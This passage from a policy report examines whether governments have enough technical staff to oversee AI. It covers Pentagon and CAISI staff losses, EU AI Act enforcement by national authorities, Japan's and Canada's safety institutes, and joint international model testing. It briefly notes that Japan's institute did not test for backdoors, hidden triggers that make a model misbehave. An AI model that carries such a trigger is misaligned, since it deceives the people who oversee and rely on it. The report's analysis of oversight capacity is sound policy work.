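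The wider CDAO had been losing people since at least early 2025. DefenseScoop's *CDAO’s future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart* named several senior officials who had left. One official blamed both the administration's workforce cuts and voluntary departures. A defence official replied that the departures showed the quality of the staff, who "continue to have opportunities in the private sector". This is part of the supply problem, because the skills that made these people useful to the Pentagon also made it easy for them to leave.

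The Pentagon also lost contractors. Defense One's *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform* (2025) quoted someone who described an 80 per cent cut in contract staff and turnover of nearly 60 per cent in the team behind Advana, the Pentagon's main data platform. Defense One (2026) later reported GAO's finding that the Pentagon did not plan to assess how its civilian staff cuts had affected productivity.

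The Pentagon's leaders defend the reorganisation. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, said it had helped the office "move much more quickly", according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Speed was the department's stated priority. Its January 2026 strategy called for an "AI first" force on a wartime footing, and an office with that aim might reasonably put engineers ahead of an ethicist. On this view, the seven posts are empty because the Pentagon chose not to fill them, and a larger supply of AI ethicists would not have changed that.

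Oversight also had problems that hiring alone would not have solved. The council that coordinates Responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials attributed the gap to other priorities, including work on a set of generative AI tools. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO they had problems during that time that the council could have helped with. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were incomplete. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs.

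### Is the American case unusual?

The well-documented US case shows that a government can attract technical staff and still end up short of them. The surge's recruits had already accepted government pay when DOGE began its dismissals, Burns had agreed to run CAISI, and the CDAO was not trying to fill seven posts it had authority for. Training more experts would not have changed any of these outcomes.

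It would also have been an inefficient way to replace the lost staff. An office that needs 40 specialists has to recruit ten a year if each stays for four years, but 40 a year if each stays for only one. With one-year stays, most of its staff will still be learning the job at any time.

The US case cannot show how often such losses happen. The same administration made the main decisions about the surge, CAISI and the Pentagon, so they are closer to one example than three. American probation rules and the unusual scale of the 2025 cuts may also have made the losses worse than they would be elsewhere. Other governments would have to publish how many technical staff leave each year, and why, before anyone could say whether the United States is an exception.

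A change of government does not always have this effect. UK AISI began under a Conservative prime minister and kept growing after Labour took office in July 2024.

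## Technical capacity of EU member-state authorities

The EU needs technically literate officials in 27 national governments as well as in Brussels. The AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, while member states enforce most of the rules on AI systems, the products and services that companies build with AI. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note from the European Parliament's research service, calls this a hybrid model. Researchers cited in the note think it could lead to uneven enforcement because member states do so much of the work.

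The act is strictest about "high-risk" systems. Some are standalone systems used in sensitive fields, such as software that ranks job applicants. Others are safety components of regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. If a recruitment company builds its ranking software on another firm's general-purpose model, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the software.

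Each member state must have at least one notifying authority and one market surveillance authority, known together as national competent authorities. A notifying authority judges which testing bodies are able to check high-risk AI systems properly before they go on sale. A market surveillance authority checks systems that are already on the market and can impose fines. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, it can also obtain a provider's documents, datasets and source code. It can make little use of these without staff who understand them.

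### What Article 70 requires

Article 70 of the EU AI Act requires member states to give their national authorities adequate money, staff and equipment. According to the European Commission's *Article 70* page, the authorities must have enough staff "permanently available" with an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data and data computing, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks. These staff must also know the relevant standards and laws. An authority that relied entirely on consultants would probably not comply.

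The article doesn't specify how many people are enough. Hardly anyone has all this knowledge, so a minimal team might consist of a machine-learning engineer, a cybersecurity specialist, a lawyer and a product-safety inspector. It also isn't entirely clear whether each authority needs the full range of skills or a country's authorities can cover it collectively. A country with 15 authorities could need 60 people under the first reading and four under the second.

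Governments must review these needs every year. Every two years, they must also report to the Commission on how much staff and money their authorities have and whether that is enough. The first reports were due on 2 August 2025 and the next are due in August 2027. The Commission passes the reports to the European AI Board, a committee of member states' representatives, which can make recommendations. Article 70 does not require anyone to publish the reports.

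The reports may also be hard to compare. In June 2025 Roberto Viola, who heads the European Commission's digital department, sent member states a reminder with instructions, titled *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). He asked detailed questions about legal powers and conflicts of interest, and asked how governments would make sure that notifying authorities had enough experts in information technology, AI and law. But he requested the staffing report in a single sentence that repeated the wording of the act, and did not ask for the number of technical staff or unfilled posts. One government could count ten engineers and another ten lawyers who sometimes handle AI cases, and both could call their staffing adequate. Governments also have a reason to call it adequate, since otherwise they would be admitting a breach of EU law.

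### Eight authorities or 2,000?

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and most missed the deadline. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) found that a week before it, 21 of them had not submitted a national law to implement the act and 13 had not announced which authorities they would use. Each country's single point of contact is the market surveillance authority that deals with the public, the Commission and other member states on its behalf. The Commission had listed one for seven of the 27 countries by mid-September (Euronews, 2025) and for eight by March 2026.

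That list is an unreliable record of what governments had done. In April it showed three of the eight (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) as awaiting a final national decision, although Slovenia's law had been in force since November. It also omitted Denmark and Finland, whose laws had taken effect in August 2025 and January 2026.

The Future of Life Institute keeps a better count, based on national laws and announcements. As of 17 June 2026, nine member states had designated both kinds of authority: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Another 12 had only a draft law, an announcement or one of the two authorities. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had designated neither. Poland's lower house passed a bill in June. Germany's law took effect on 29 July, which probably brings the total to ten of the 27 member states, almost a year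 after the deadline.

*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) reports more progress. Its database, published in September, lists 72 bodies in 30 countries (the EU's members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and treats only Bulgaria and Iceland as undecided. It seems to include bodies that governments are expected to appoint but may not have appointed yet. For example, it has entries for Austria and Belgium, which had made no appointments as of June. It also lists only 41 market surveillance authorities, and since Ireland alone has 15, it must omit many of the smaller ones elsewhere.

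The highest figure comes from *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS. It doesn't conflict with the other figures because it counts something else. By default under the AI Act, the authority that already checks a regulated product also checks any AI in it. EU law has such authorities for 38 categories of product, from toys to fertilisers, and in some countries they are regional. CMS's examples include Greece's recycling agency and an economic inspectorate in Madeira. These bodies existed long before the act, so a country could have dozens of them on the list without having chosen one to lead.

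The law firm CMS doubts that most of the 2,000 authorities could understand an AI system's source code. The doubt is reasonable, though CMS has clients who may well prefer not to hand over their code. If each authority hired one AI specialist, the EU would need 2,000 of them, about 14 times the entire staff of the AI Office. Most of these authorities will rarely meet a difficult AI case, so they don't need their own specialist, but they do need one they can consult.

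Designation is weak evidence of capacity, because an authority can be designated without having any technical staff. All 27 member states have named the bodies that protect fundamental rights under the AI Act, 208 of them by CMS's count, probably because naming an existing body takes little work. A country can also have some capacity before it designates authorities to enforce the act. Austria had designated none by June 2026, but its broadcasting and telecoms regulator already ran an AI Service Desk to help with the act.

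A country may designate its authorities late for reasons other than a lack of experts. In Germany, slow politics explains at least part of the delay. Pinto found that the first draft law dated from before the 2025 federal election. The new cabinet did not adopt its own draft until February 2026.

### Five countries compared

The table shows how four larger or wealthier countries and one small one have organised the work.

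| Country | Lead authority | Other authorities | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Bundesnetzagentur, the existing network regulator | Existing product and sector regulators | Law in force since 29 July 2026 |
| Spain | AESIA, an AI supervisory agency founded in 2023 | Some sector regulators | Draft law (June 2026) |
| Ireland | The enterprise minister, then a planned National AI Office | 15 existing bodies carry out market surveillance | Regulations made in 2025 |
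| Netherlands | The data protection authority and the digital infrastructure inspectorate, jointly | Ten sector authorities, including these two | Draft law (April 2026) |
| Slovenia | AKOS, the existing telecoms regulator | Several for market surveillance, five notifying authorities | Law in force since November 2025 |

Germany chose a large regulator that already oversees energy and telecoms networks. Four days before most of the act's remaining rules began to apply, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced that it was becoming the market surveillance authority, single point of contact and place to send complaints, "effective immediately". Such a regulator already has lawyers, inspectors and experience dealing with big companies, but it has to hire AI specialists or train its existing staff.

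Spain founded a specialised agency before the AI Act became law, which gave the agency about three years to recruit. The bill that would settle its powers was still a draft in June 2026, so the agency may have had experts before it had the legal powers to use them. Germany's regulator, by contrast, got its powers all at once and may have had to look for experts. According to CMS, the Spanish bill would make the agency responsible for enforcing most of the act's outright bans, as well as the rules on transparency and on high-risk systems in five fields, including employment and education.

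Ireland gave the job of enforcing the EU AI Act to 15 existing bodies, including the central bank, the media regulator, the data protection commission and the health and safety authority. It planned to add a National AI Office by August 2026 to coordinate them. When the EU's AI Office investigates a company's AI system, national authorities must help where necessary, for instance with an inspection. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so Irish authorities may get more technical work than the country's size suggests.

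The Dutch draft law would make each of ten sector authorities responsible for both market surveillance and approving testing bodies, with two of the ten coordinating the rest. Cabas Arráiz classes the Netherlands as centralised under its data protection authority, while the Future of Life Institute calls it decentralised. The number of separate offices that would have to evaluate an AI system by themselves is a better guide than these labels to how many experts a country needs.

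Slovenia has only about two million people but has divided the work between several authorities, while the smaller Cyprus gave all of it to its Commissioner of Communications. Some of the new work at AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, is not very technical. Its *Single point of contact* page describes it as a link between EU institutions, other countries' authorities and people in Slovenia. A capable official without a technical background could do that, but not the evaluations that market surveillance may require.

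Four of the five countries rely on existing institutions, as did most of the 14 national plans that Pinto studied. None of these designations shows how many AI specialists an authority employs. Ranking the five by capacity would require each authority's budget, its numbers of funded and filled posts, and the number of its staff who can test an AI system. A new agency with 20 engineers could be better prepared than an old regulator with thousands of employees, unless that regulator already has a good data-science team.

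### Twenty specialists and 15 authorities

When a country has few AI specialists, where they work matters a great deal. Suppose a country has 20 specialists and, like Ireland, 15 market surveillance authorities. If it spreads the specialists as evenly as possible, five authorities get two each and the other ten get one.

Suppose also that a full evaluation of a high-risk system takes four people two months, because it requires knowledge of machine learning, data, security and the type of system being evaluated. None of the 15 authorities has four specialists. If all 20 specialists worked in one office, they could form five teams. With ten working months a year, each team could finish five evaluations, for a total of 25.

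The scattered specialists have the same total hours, but they could match the central office's 25 evaluations a year only if each were good at everything and the cases arrived evenly across authorities. Cases will probably arrive unevenly. If eight suspicious recruitment systems turned up in one year, an employment authority with two specialists would need more than three years to evaluate them, while the specialist at the lift inspectorate might have nothing to do. The central office could evaluate all eight in about four months.

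Departures also do more damage when specialists are spread across many authorities. If each specialist has a 15 per cent chance of leaving in a given year, the central office loses about three of its 20. There is an 80 per cent chance that at least one of the ten authorities with a single specialist loses its only expert. A lone specialist also has no colleague to check results and no senior post to move into, which makes leaving more likely.

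The argument for spreading them out is that AI specialists don't know enough about the sectors. A tester can establish that a program misses 8 per cent of tumours in breast scans, but someone who knows medical devices has to judge whether that is worse than current practice and what should happen next. CMS likewise argues that nobody can now regulate banks without regulating how they use AI. The act normally leaves AI in financial services to the financial supervisors. It also has special requirements for the authorities that oversee police and border systems, so a country could not easily put everything in one office.

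A mixed arrangement would probably work best. The country could keep 12 specialists in a central pool, enough for three teams and 15 evaluations a year, and place the other eight in the authorities with the most AI cases. Inspectors in the seven authorities without a specialist would need enough training to notice a problem and ask the pool for help, which is much easier to teach than model evaluation.

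Ireland's planned office and the two Dutch coordinators could provide such a pool, but only if they employ people who test systems. An office that only arranges meetings between 15 authorities would increase the demand for staff without adding expertise.

### Borrowing experts from the EU

The AI Act also lets member states share experts. The most technical of these arrangements is the scientific panel, a group of up to 60 independent experts whom the Commission selects for renewable two-year terms. The panel must include one to three nationals from each EU member state and from each of Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. Up to a fifth of the experts can come from elsewhere, so the EU can consult some researchers whom the AI Office could not hire because of its citizenship rule.

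The panel mainly supports the AI Office, for example by warning it about a model that may pose a systemic risk. National market surveillance authorities can also ask the panel for help. Pinto writes that this guarantees all member states equal access to expertise, but each state may not get much of it. If all 60 experts gave 20 days a year and spent half of that on national requests, member states would share 600 days, or about 22 days each. The two-month evaluation by four people in the example above takes nearly 170 working days, so 600 days would cover three or four such evaluations across the EU. The panel can't replace national staff, but it could be very useful for advice on how to run a test or interpret a disputed result.

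Member states may also have to pay for the experts' time, since the act allows the EU to charge them for it. The 2026 amendments to the act set the charge at the daily rate the Commission itself pays.

The European AI Board helps member states share experience but does not provide them with staff. It has one representative per member state and was already meeting in September 2024, when ministries stood in for authorities that did not yet exist. In *MS nominations for Phase III AI Board Subgroups*, the AI Office asked each government to nominate one technical-level person from its single point of contact, plus a substitute, for the permanent sub-group of market surveillance authorities. Countries without a contact point had nobody who fitted this description. Delegates can learn good methods from other countries, but their own countries still need staff to apply them.

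Article 84 of the act also provides for EU testing support structures that can give national authorities independent technical advice. Shared laboratories make sense for expensive equipment and for rare specialists who would not have enough work in one small country. Authorities can also propose joint investigations with the Commission, which would let a small team learn from a more experienced one on a real case.

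An authority can use this help only if it recognises that it has a problem and can describe it well enough for an outside expert to start work. A country with no specialists would find that hard, so the arrangements may help moderately well-staffed authorities more than the weakest ones.

### The 2026 amendments

In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules that would have tested national authorities most. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, six days before the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply. It delayed those duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. It also gave governments until August 2027 to open a regulatory sandbox, which national authorities have to supervise.

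The regulation gives the "delayed establishment of national competent authorities" as one reason for the postponement, alongside missing technical standards and guidance. The European Commission had already named late designations as a problem when it proposed the changes in November 2025. The recitals that explain the new dates do not mention a shortage of experts, though governments could have been late in setting up authorities because they lacked a law, a budget or people.

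The European Parliament instead emphasized standards and support measures. It approved the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and its summary of the vote, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026), attributes the new dates to the need to have these ready.

The Commission proposed that the duties begin six or 12 months after it confirmed that enough standards and other compliance tools were available, and no later than the present dates. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, both preferred fixed dates. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but it will arrive whether or not the authorities have any staff. The Commission's proposal would not have guaranteed that the authorities had staff either, because it tied the start to the availability of tools for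 companies.

The amendments also moved some supervision from member states to the AI Office. *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a set of European Commission slides for national officials, lists "Lack of technical experts" among the challenges of supervising AI systems, along with the growing number of applications built on general-purpose models and the development of AI agents. The Commission didn't specify who lacked the experts, but it most likely meant national authorities, since its proposed remedy was to draw on the AI Office's expertise. The final regulation justifies the transfer by "coherence, clarity and effectiveness" and doesn't repeat the point about experts.

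The AI Office now has sole responsibility for AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI systems that are, or are built into, the very large platforms and search engines regulated under the EU's Digital Services Act. ChatGPT qualifies on both grounds, and Uuk reported in October that the Commission has designated it a very large search engine. Even where the same company made the model and the system, national authorities still supervise AI systems in several fields, including regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, as well as systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.

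The transfer pools scarce experts much as the central office in the example does. Without it, 27 countries might each have needed people who could investigate ChatGPT. The transfer also gives more work to an office that was already short of evaluators. The regulation entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources" and calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but makes both subject to the EU's ordinary budget process. The office can recover the cost of its investigations from companies that break the rules, which may help with funding but not with recruitment.

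Member states still do much of the supervision. If a small company builds a recruitment tool on OpenAI's model, a national authority supervises the tool. That may be harder than supervising ChatGPT, because the authority has to work out whether a biased ranking comes from the tool or from OpenAI's model, which the AI Office oversees. If an employer uses ChatGPT to rank applicants, the AI Office supervises OpenAI and the national authority supervises the employer.

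An authority that suspects a breach in one of the AI Office's cases can ask the office to step in, and the office must reply within four months. The request must name the company, set out the facts, identify the rules at issue and give "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for the suspicion. To give such reasons about a chatbot, an official needs to have tested it or to understand someone else's test. A country with no such officials could still pass on complaints from the public, but it would have trouble turning them into a request that the office must answer.

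The bodies that test products before sale may run short of time as well. The Commission had warned that there might be too few approved testing bodies when the rules began to apply. Under some conditions, the amendments let bodies already approved under certain product-safety laws assess high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for AI in products begin. Bodies that want to continue will need approval under the AI Act, and the notifying authorities will need people who can judge their applications.

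## Technical capacity of governments outside the major AI powers

An EU member state with no AI specialists can ask the AI Office or the scientific panel for help. Most other governments have nobody comparable to ask, and companies in the United States and China build almost all the models they might want to test. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places with no frontier developer of their own, including Britain and the EU. It identifies bodies that evaluate AI in 11 of the 20, seven of them outside Britain and the EU: Australia, Canada, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Switzerland.

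### National AI safety institutes

Reliable staff counts for these institutes are scarce, with Japan the main exception. The table covers five of the seven.

| Country | Founded or announced | Staff | Budget | Work on evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | 31 (April 2026) | ¥380 million, then ¥8.8 billion (supplementary budgets, fiscal 2024 and 2025) | Testing guides, a free testing tool, joint tests |
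| Canada | November 2024 | No reliable figure | C$50 million over five years, plus C$50 million promised in June 2026 | Joint tests, including in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu |
| Singapore | May 2024 | No reliable figure | About S$10 million a year (unconfirmed) | Joint tests, guidance on testing AI systems |
| South Korea | May 2024 | No reliable figure | No reliable figure | Joint tests |
| India | January 2025 | No reliable figure | No reliable figure | Not in the joint tests |

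The May 2024 dates for South Korea and Singapore are when they introduced their institutes at a summit in Seoul, according to Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* Singapore's budget and India's date are less certain because they come from veda.ng, a personal website. Australia committed A$29.9 million to its institute, according to hey.paris, another personal site.

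The Japanese figures come from the Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), an unusually frank draft plan for strengthening the Japan AI Safety Institute. Some of the institute's 31 staff also work for other public research bodies. Its director, Akiko Murakami, is also an executive at the insurer Sompo, according to the institute's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026).

The Cabinet Office concluded that the institute could not build its own evaluation tools or evaluate models itself. The institute also did not look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. It had produced only safety guides for companies, and the Cabinet Office blamed a lack of staff and money.

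A government institute's published output can be a poor guide to its technical capacity, because contractors may have done the work. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) lists among the institute's achievements a free, open-source testing tool released in September 2025. This is probably the tool that, according to the Cabinet Office, NEC and other contractors built and the institute published under its own name.

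Part of Japan's shortage of experts came from the way the government organised those it had. The Cabinet Office noted that state research institutes already knew a good deal about AI safety, but the AI Safety Institute could only use their finished work and had no say in what they worked on next.

The Japanese government has since raised the institute's supplementary budget from about $2.5 million to about $59 million in a year, at the Cabinet Office's exchange rate. On 19 December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called for a staff of 200, on the British model. The Cabinet Office plans to grow more slowly, to 60 people in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028. With 60 staff, $59 million is nearly $1 million per person, about three times what UK AISI spends. The money is a one-off and has to cover equipment and outside research on robots, but Japan now seems shorter of people than of money.

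To grow quickly, the institute is hiring researchers and asking ministries to lend it about 13 officials for one or two years. Only three of them would work on AI security. The others would run the office, deal with foreign institutes, write guidelines for sectors such as health care or survey how people use AI. The governing party also wants to let the institute pay more than ordinary civil-service salaries, as UK AISI does.

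Canada relies more on researchers who keep their existing jobs. Its institute, also abbreviated to CAISI, funds academics through the research organisation CIFAR and commissions projects from the National Research Council. By late 2025 it had started 13 projects with the council, including work on deepfake detection and the risks of AI agents (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Question Period Note*, 2025). The CIFAR programme awarded C$2.4 million in 2025 (Davidson, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*, 2026).

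This arrangement avoids the pay problem because professors can work on AI safety for the government without taking a government salary. But academics propose many of the research topics, such as bias against dialects and fake evidence in court, and a minister cannot use a research grant to find out within days whether a new model is dangerous.

Canada now seems to want to do more of its own testing. In June 2026 the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) announced a strategy that would expand the institute's evaluations of AI models, and DLA Piper (2026) puts the funding at C$50 million. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that the National Research Council had recently advertised for people to evaluate frontier models. Canada is starting with little capacity. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs the campaign group AI Governance and Safety Canada, told a parliamentary committee that the institute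 had a "very small budget" and no mandate to monitor autonomous agents, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

Singapore has put more effort into methods that others can use, such as its voluntary 2026 starter kit for testing applications built on language models. India was slower to decide on an AI safety institute. Japan's was already four months old in June 2024, when Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024) examined whether India needed one.

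### What the international network offers

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. It began work in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Britain coordinates it.

The network ran three joint testing exercises in its first nine months. The one in February 2025 tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and Kenya took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Small institutes have the most to offer in language testing. A native Telugu speaker can tell whether a model's polite refusal still gives away dangerous information, while a tester in London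 who doesn't speak Telugu has to rely on a translation.

The July 2025 joint exercise tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). Only three members ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). So a country can take part in an exercise without having the staff to run its hardest tests.

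These exercises mainly served to improve testing methods. UK AISI said the third aimed to advance the science of testing agents and work towards common practices. Members learn how to run a test and can compare their results with those of more experienced teams, but they do not get an assessment of each new model when it is released.

In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guide to best practice. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and draw out a model's full ability. France's institute published separate advice for evaluators with few resources, which is probably more useful to a team of five than another benchmark. It recommends that they identify which decision a test will inform and what result would change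 it, then start with light tests and go deeper only if those find something.

### Countries without an institute

Kenya belongs to the network, although Schwab and colleagues list no Kenyan organization among their 11 evaluation bodies. A Kenyan bill introduced in 2026 would have a regulator accredit AI auditors, as would a Nigerian bill. Neither had passed by the end of July. If they pass, each regulator will need staff who can judge auditors and may have few candidates to choose from. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) found no fully published independent audit of an AI system in use anywhere in sub-Saharan Africa.

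Foreign funders have paid for some lighter checks. Galdon Clavell and Magaard's organisation, Eticas, carried out 13 assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region with GIZ, the German development agency. In Kenya it looked at chatbots that advise farmers and help people find government services. The developers shared code and data willingly, and the assessments found practical problems in every system. But a team that fixed all the problems in its system earned no certificate and no advantage in winning contracts.

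Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion up to 2028, but less than half of one per cent of that is for oversight and governance. That is at most about $21 million in total, less than a third of what UK AISI spends in a year. A binding rule requires Brazilian courts to have the impact assessments of their AI audited. A broader AI bill, which would impose duties to evaluate models, was still before the legislature in July 2026.

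Chile has some of the technical experts it needs to govern AI but no regulator for them to work in. Since 2021 GobLab, a research group at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, has examined more than a dozen of the government's own models for bias and transparency. An AI bill with four mandatory evaluation provisions has been in the legislature since 2024, and training more evaluators would not revive it. Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that academics, companies and civil society had all opposed the government's revised text, and that the administration that took office in March 2026 had not supported it.

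Ajay writes in a forum post, *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital*, that governments in South-East Asia have mostly turned to checking AI systems already in use because they have no leverage over the computing power behind frontier models. The post is based on conversations with people who deal with the region's policymakers, so it is weak evidence of what any one government has decided.

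### What readiness indices measure

International rankings of "AI readiness" may offer a quick way to see which governments can cope with AI. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index combines indicators of digital infrastructure, workers' skills and labour policy, innovation, and regulation. The 2024 Government AI Readiness Index, by the consultancy Oxford Insights, averages scores for government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure.

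*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports that rich countries score much higher on the IMF's index. On a second index, developed countries have a large lead in the technology-sector pillar, while low- and middle-income countries generally lag in governance and data infrastructure.

An index that covers most countries has to use data available for most countries, such as how many people are online or whether the government has an AI strategy. Few governments publish how many of their staff can evaluate an AI model. Suppose a country scores 60, 50 and 70 on three equally weighted pillars, for an average of 60. If better broadband and open data raise the last score to 85, the average rises to 65. If the country instead hires 20 evaluators, it gains the ability to test models, but its score may not change.

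Japan, for example, is rich and well connected, and it has many engineers, an AI law and a national plan. All of these raise a country's score on such indices, but Japan's own Cabinet Office found that the country's safety institute could not evaluate a model.

A low score is probably more informative, because a government that lacks reliable internet access, usable data and people with basic digital skills is unlikely to have a team of model evaluators that the index missed. *Advancing a Global Framework* also cites a World Bank report that lists talent shortages, poor infrastructure and dependence on others' technology as major obstacles to AI governance in developing countries. But an index describes a whole country, so it cannot show whether the software that decides who gets a benefit there works properly.

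### Borrowing other people's expertise

For a government with few experts, the cheapest option is to rely on another government's tests. UK AISI and CAISI publish some of their results, and allies can get more. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, risks and evaluation methods, according to the UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). They were still "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The two countries can share sensitive information through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Countries outside the alliance, such as Kenya and Chile, do not have that channel.

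Governments that rely on foreign testing let someone else decide what to test and what to publish. When the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing test results, foreign readers could do nothing to change that. NIST (2026) had announced in February that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. That is normal for a national agency, but other governments should bear it in mind when they adopt its methods.

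Foreign tests may also miss local problems. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite three audits, published in 2021 and 2022, of commercial face- and speech-recognition services in India. Services that performed well on Western benchmarks did much worse with Indian faces and voices. Frontier language models are a different technology, but a similar concern prompted the network's exercise on languages.

A country that depends on others can also lose access to the models. Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI limited the early release of a new model to the United States, and Anthropic shut off two of its models altogether because it could not reliably exclude foreign nationals. Digital Journal's *OpenAI to launch new model after US freeze* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release its models to the public on 9 July,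 about two weeks later. In the meantime, even a government with excellent staff could not have checked the American assessment itself without a special arrangement.

Countries can pool their experts in a regional body. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes an African AI safety institute that would do research and testing, train officials and represent the continent abroad. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024, and a 2025 declaration announced a $60 billion fund for infrastructure, talent and AI companies. In July 2026, Kenya was still the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes, and no African regional body belonged to it.

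Pooling experts would leave each country with little of their time. Suppose an African institute had 30 specialists and, as in the earlier example, four people needed two months to evaluate a high-risk system. Seven teams could complete 35 evaluations a year, fewer than one for each of the African Union's 55 members. Members would have to agree on whose systems to evaluate first, and the larger contributors would expect theirs to be among the first. Pooling makes much more sense for work that every member needs, such as testing a popular chatbot in Swahili or Hausa, because one evaluation could serve many countries.

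Larger countries can help their neighbours directly. Japan's institute has sent lecturers to courses run by the country's aid agency, and the Cabinet Office wants the institute to give technical help to emerging economies. Japan and three other countries have promised $85 million for AI access in the Indo-Pacific, according to *Japan, 3 Others Pledge 85 M. Dlrs for Indo-Pacific AI Access* (2026). A government would struggle to learn to test models it can't use, but access alone doesn't give it the ability to judge them.

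Such cooperation often takes place on a bigger power's terms. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* cites Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, which Japan and South Korea joined early despite growing distrust of the United States. Brookings argues that middle powers still default to a framework convened by Washington where they have not built their own.

The United Nations is open to every country, which makes it attractive to governments with no powerful ally. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI to summarise research every year without recommending particular policies. Its summaries can give a ministry with no researchers a free and fairly neutral overview. The *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the 2023 AI summit in Britain, already provides a similar overview of general-purpose AI, and its second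 edition came out in February 2026. Neither covers individual decisions, such as whether a hospital should switch off a particular system.

The UN's work on building national capacity has produced little that would let a government test a model. The easiest results to identify are documents, such as *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from ITU, the UN's telecoms agency, and Galdon Clavell's study of AI in Latin America and the Caribbean for the UN Development Programme. Reports help officials learn the subject, but a better measure of capacity-building would be how many officials it trained and how many were still in post two years later.

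Rivalry between the major powers also affects this work. China set up a group of countries at the UN in 2024 to promote AI capacity-building, and in 2025 it proposed a world AI organisation based in Shanghai. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the US and China as moving further apart. A small state that accepts training from one of them may also be steered toward buying that country's models.

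### Frontier models or local systems?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard think governments in poorer countries should prioritize the AI systems already making decisions about their citizens. Researchers have counted 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments in a decade across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and South-East Asia. They argue that the new safety institutes will not close this gap because governments designed them to study frontier models rather than systems in use.

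In one of their own audits, between 2019 and 2020, they examined a model that a Latin American government used to identify children at risk. The model scored 3.9 million children and flagged the top 5 per cent. Its developers reported an accuracy measure of 0.94, meaning that a child who was later separated from their family would score higher than one who was not about 94 per cent of the time. But the model caught only 73 per cent of the separations.

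About three in every 1,000 children were separated. If that rate and the model's error rates held for all 3.9 million children, the model would flag about 8,500 of the 11,700 children who would be separated and miss the other 3,200. It would raise 195,000 alerts, of which only about one in 23 would concern a child who was later separated. The audit also found that the model scored 16- and 17-year-olds even though its training data included none. A good statistician with access to the data could have found all this without knowing anything about frontier AI.

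The government never released that audit. Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that the main problem is a lack of funded demand, not of skilled people, and that auditors will appear once someone with leverage requires audits and pays for them. They want development banks and charities to make independent evaluation a condition of their grants. Eticas sells audits and Galdon Clavell heads the auditors' professional association, so both would benefit. Their experience shows that a funder can get an audit done in difficult conditions, but not that there would be enough auditors if every funder asked for one at once.

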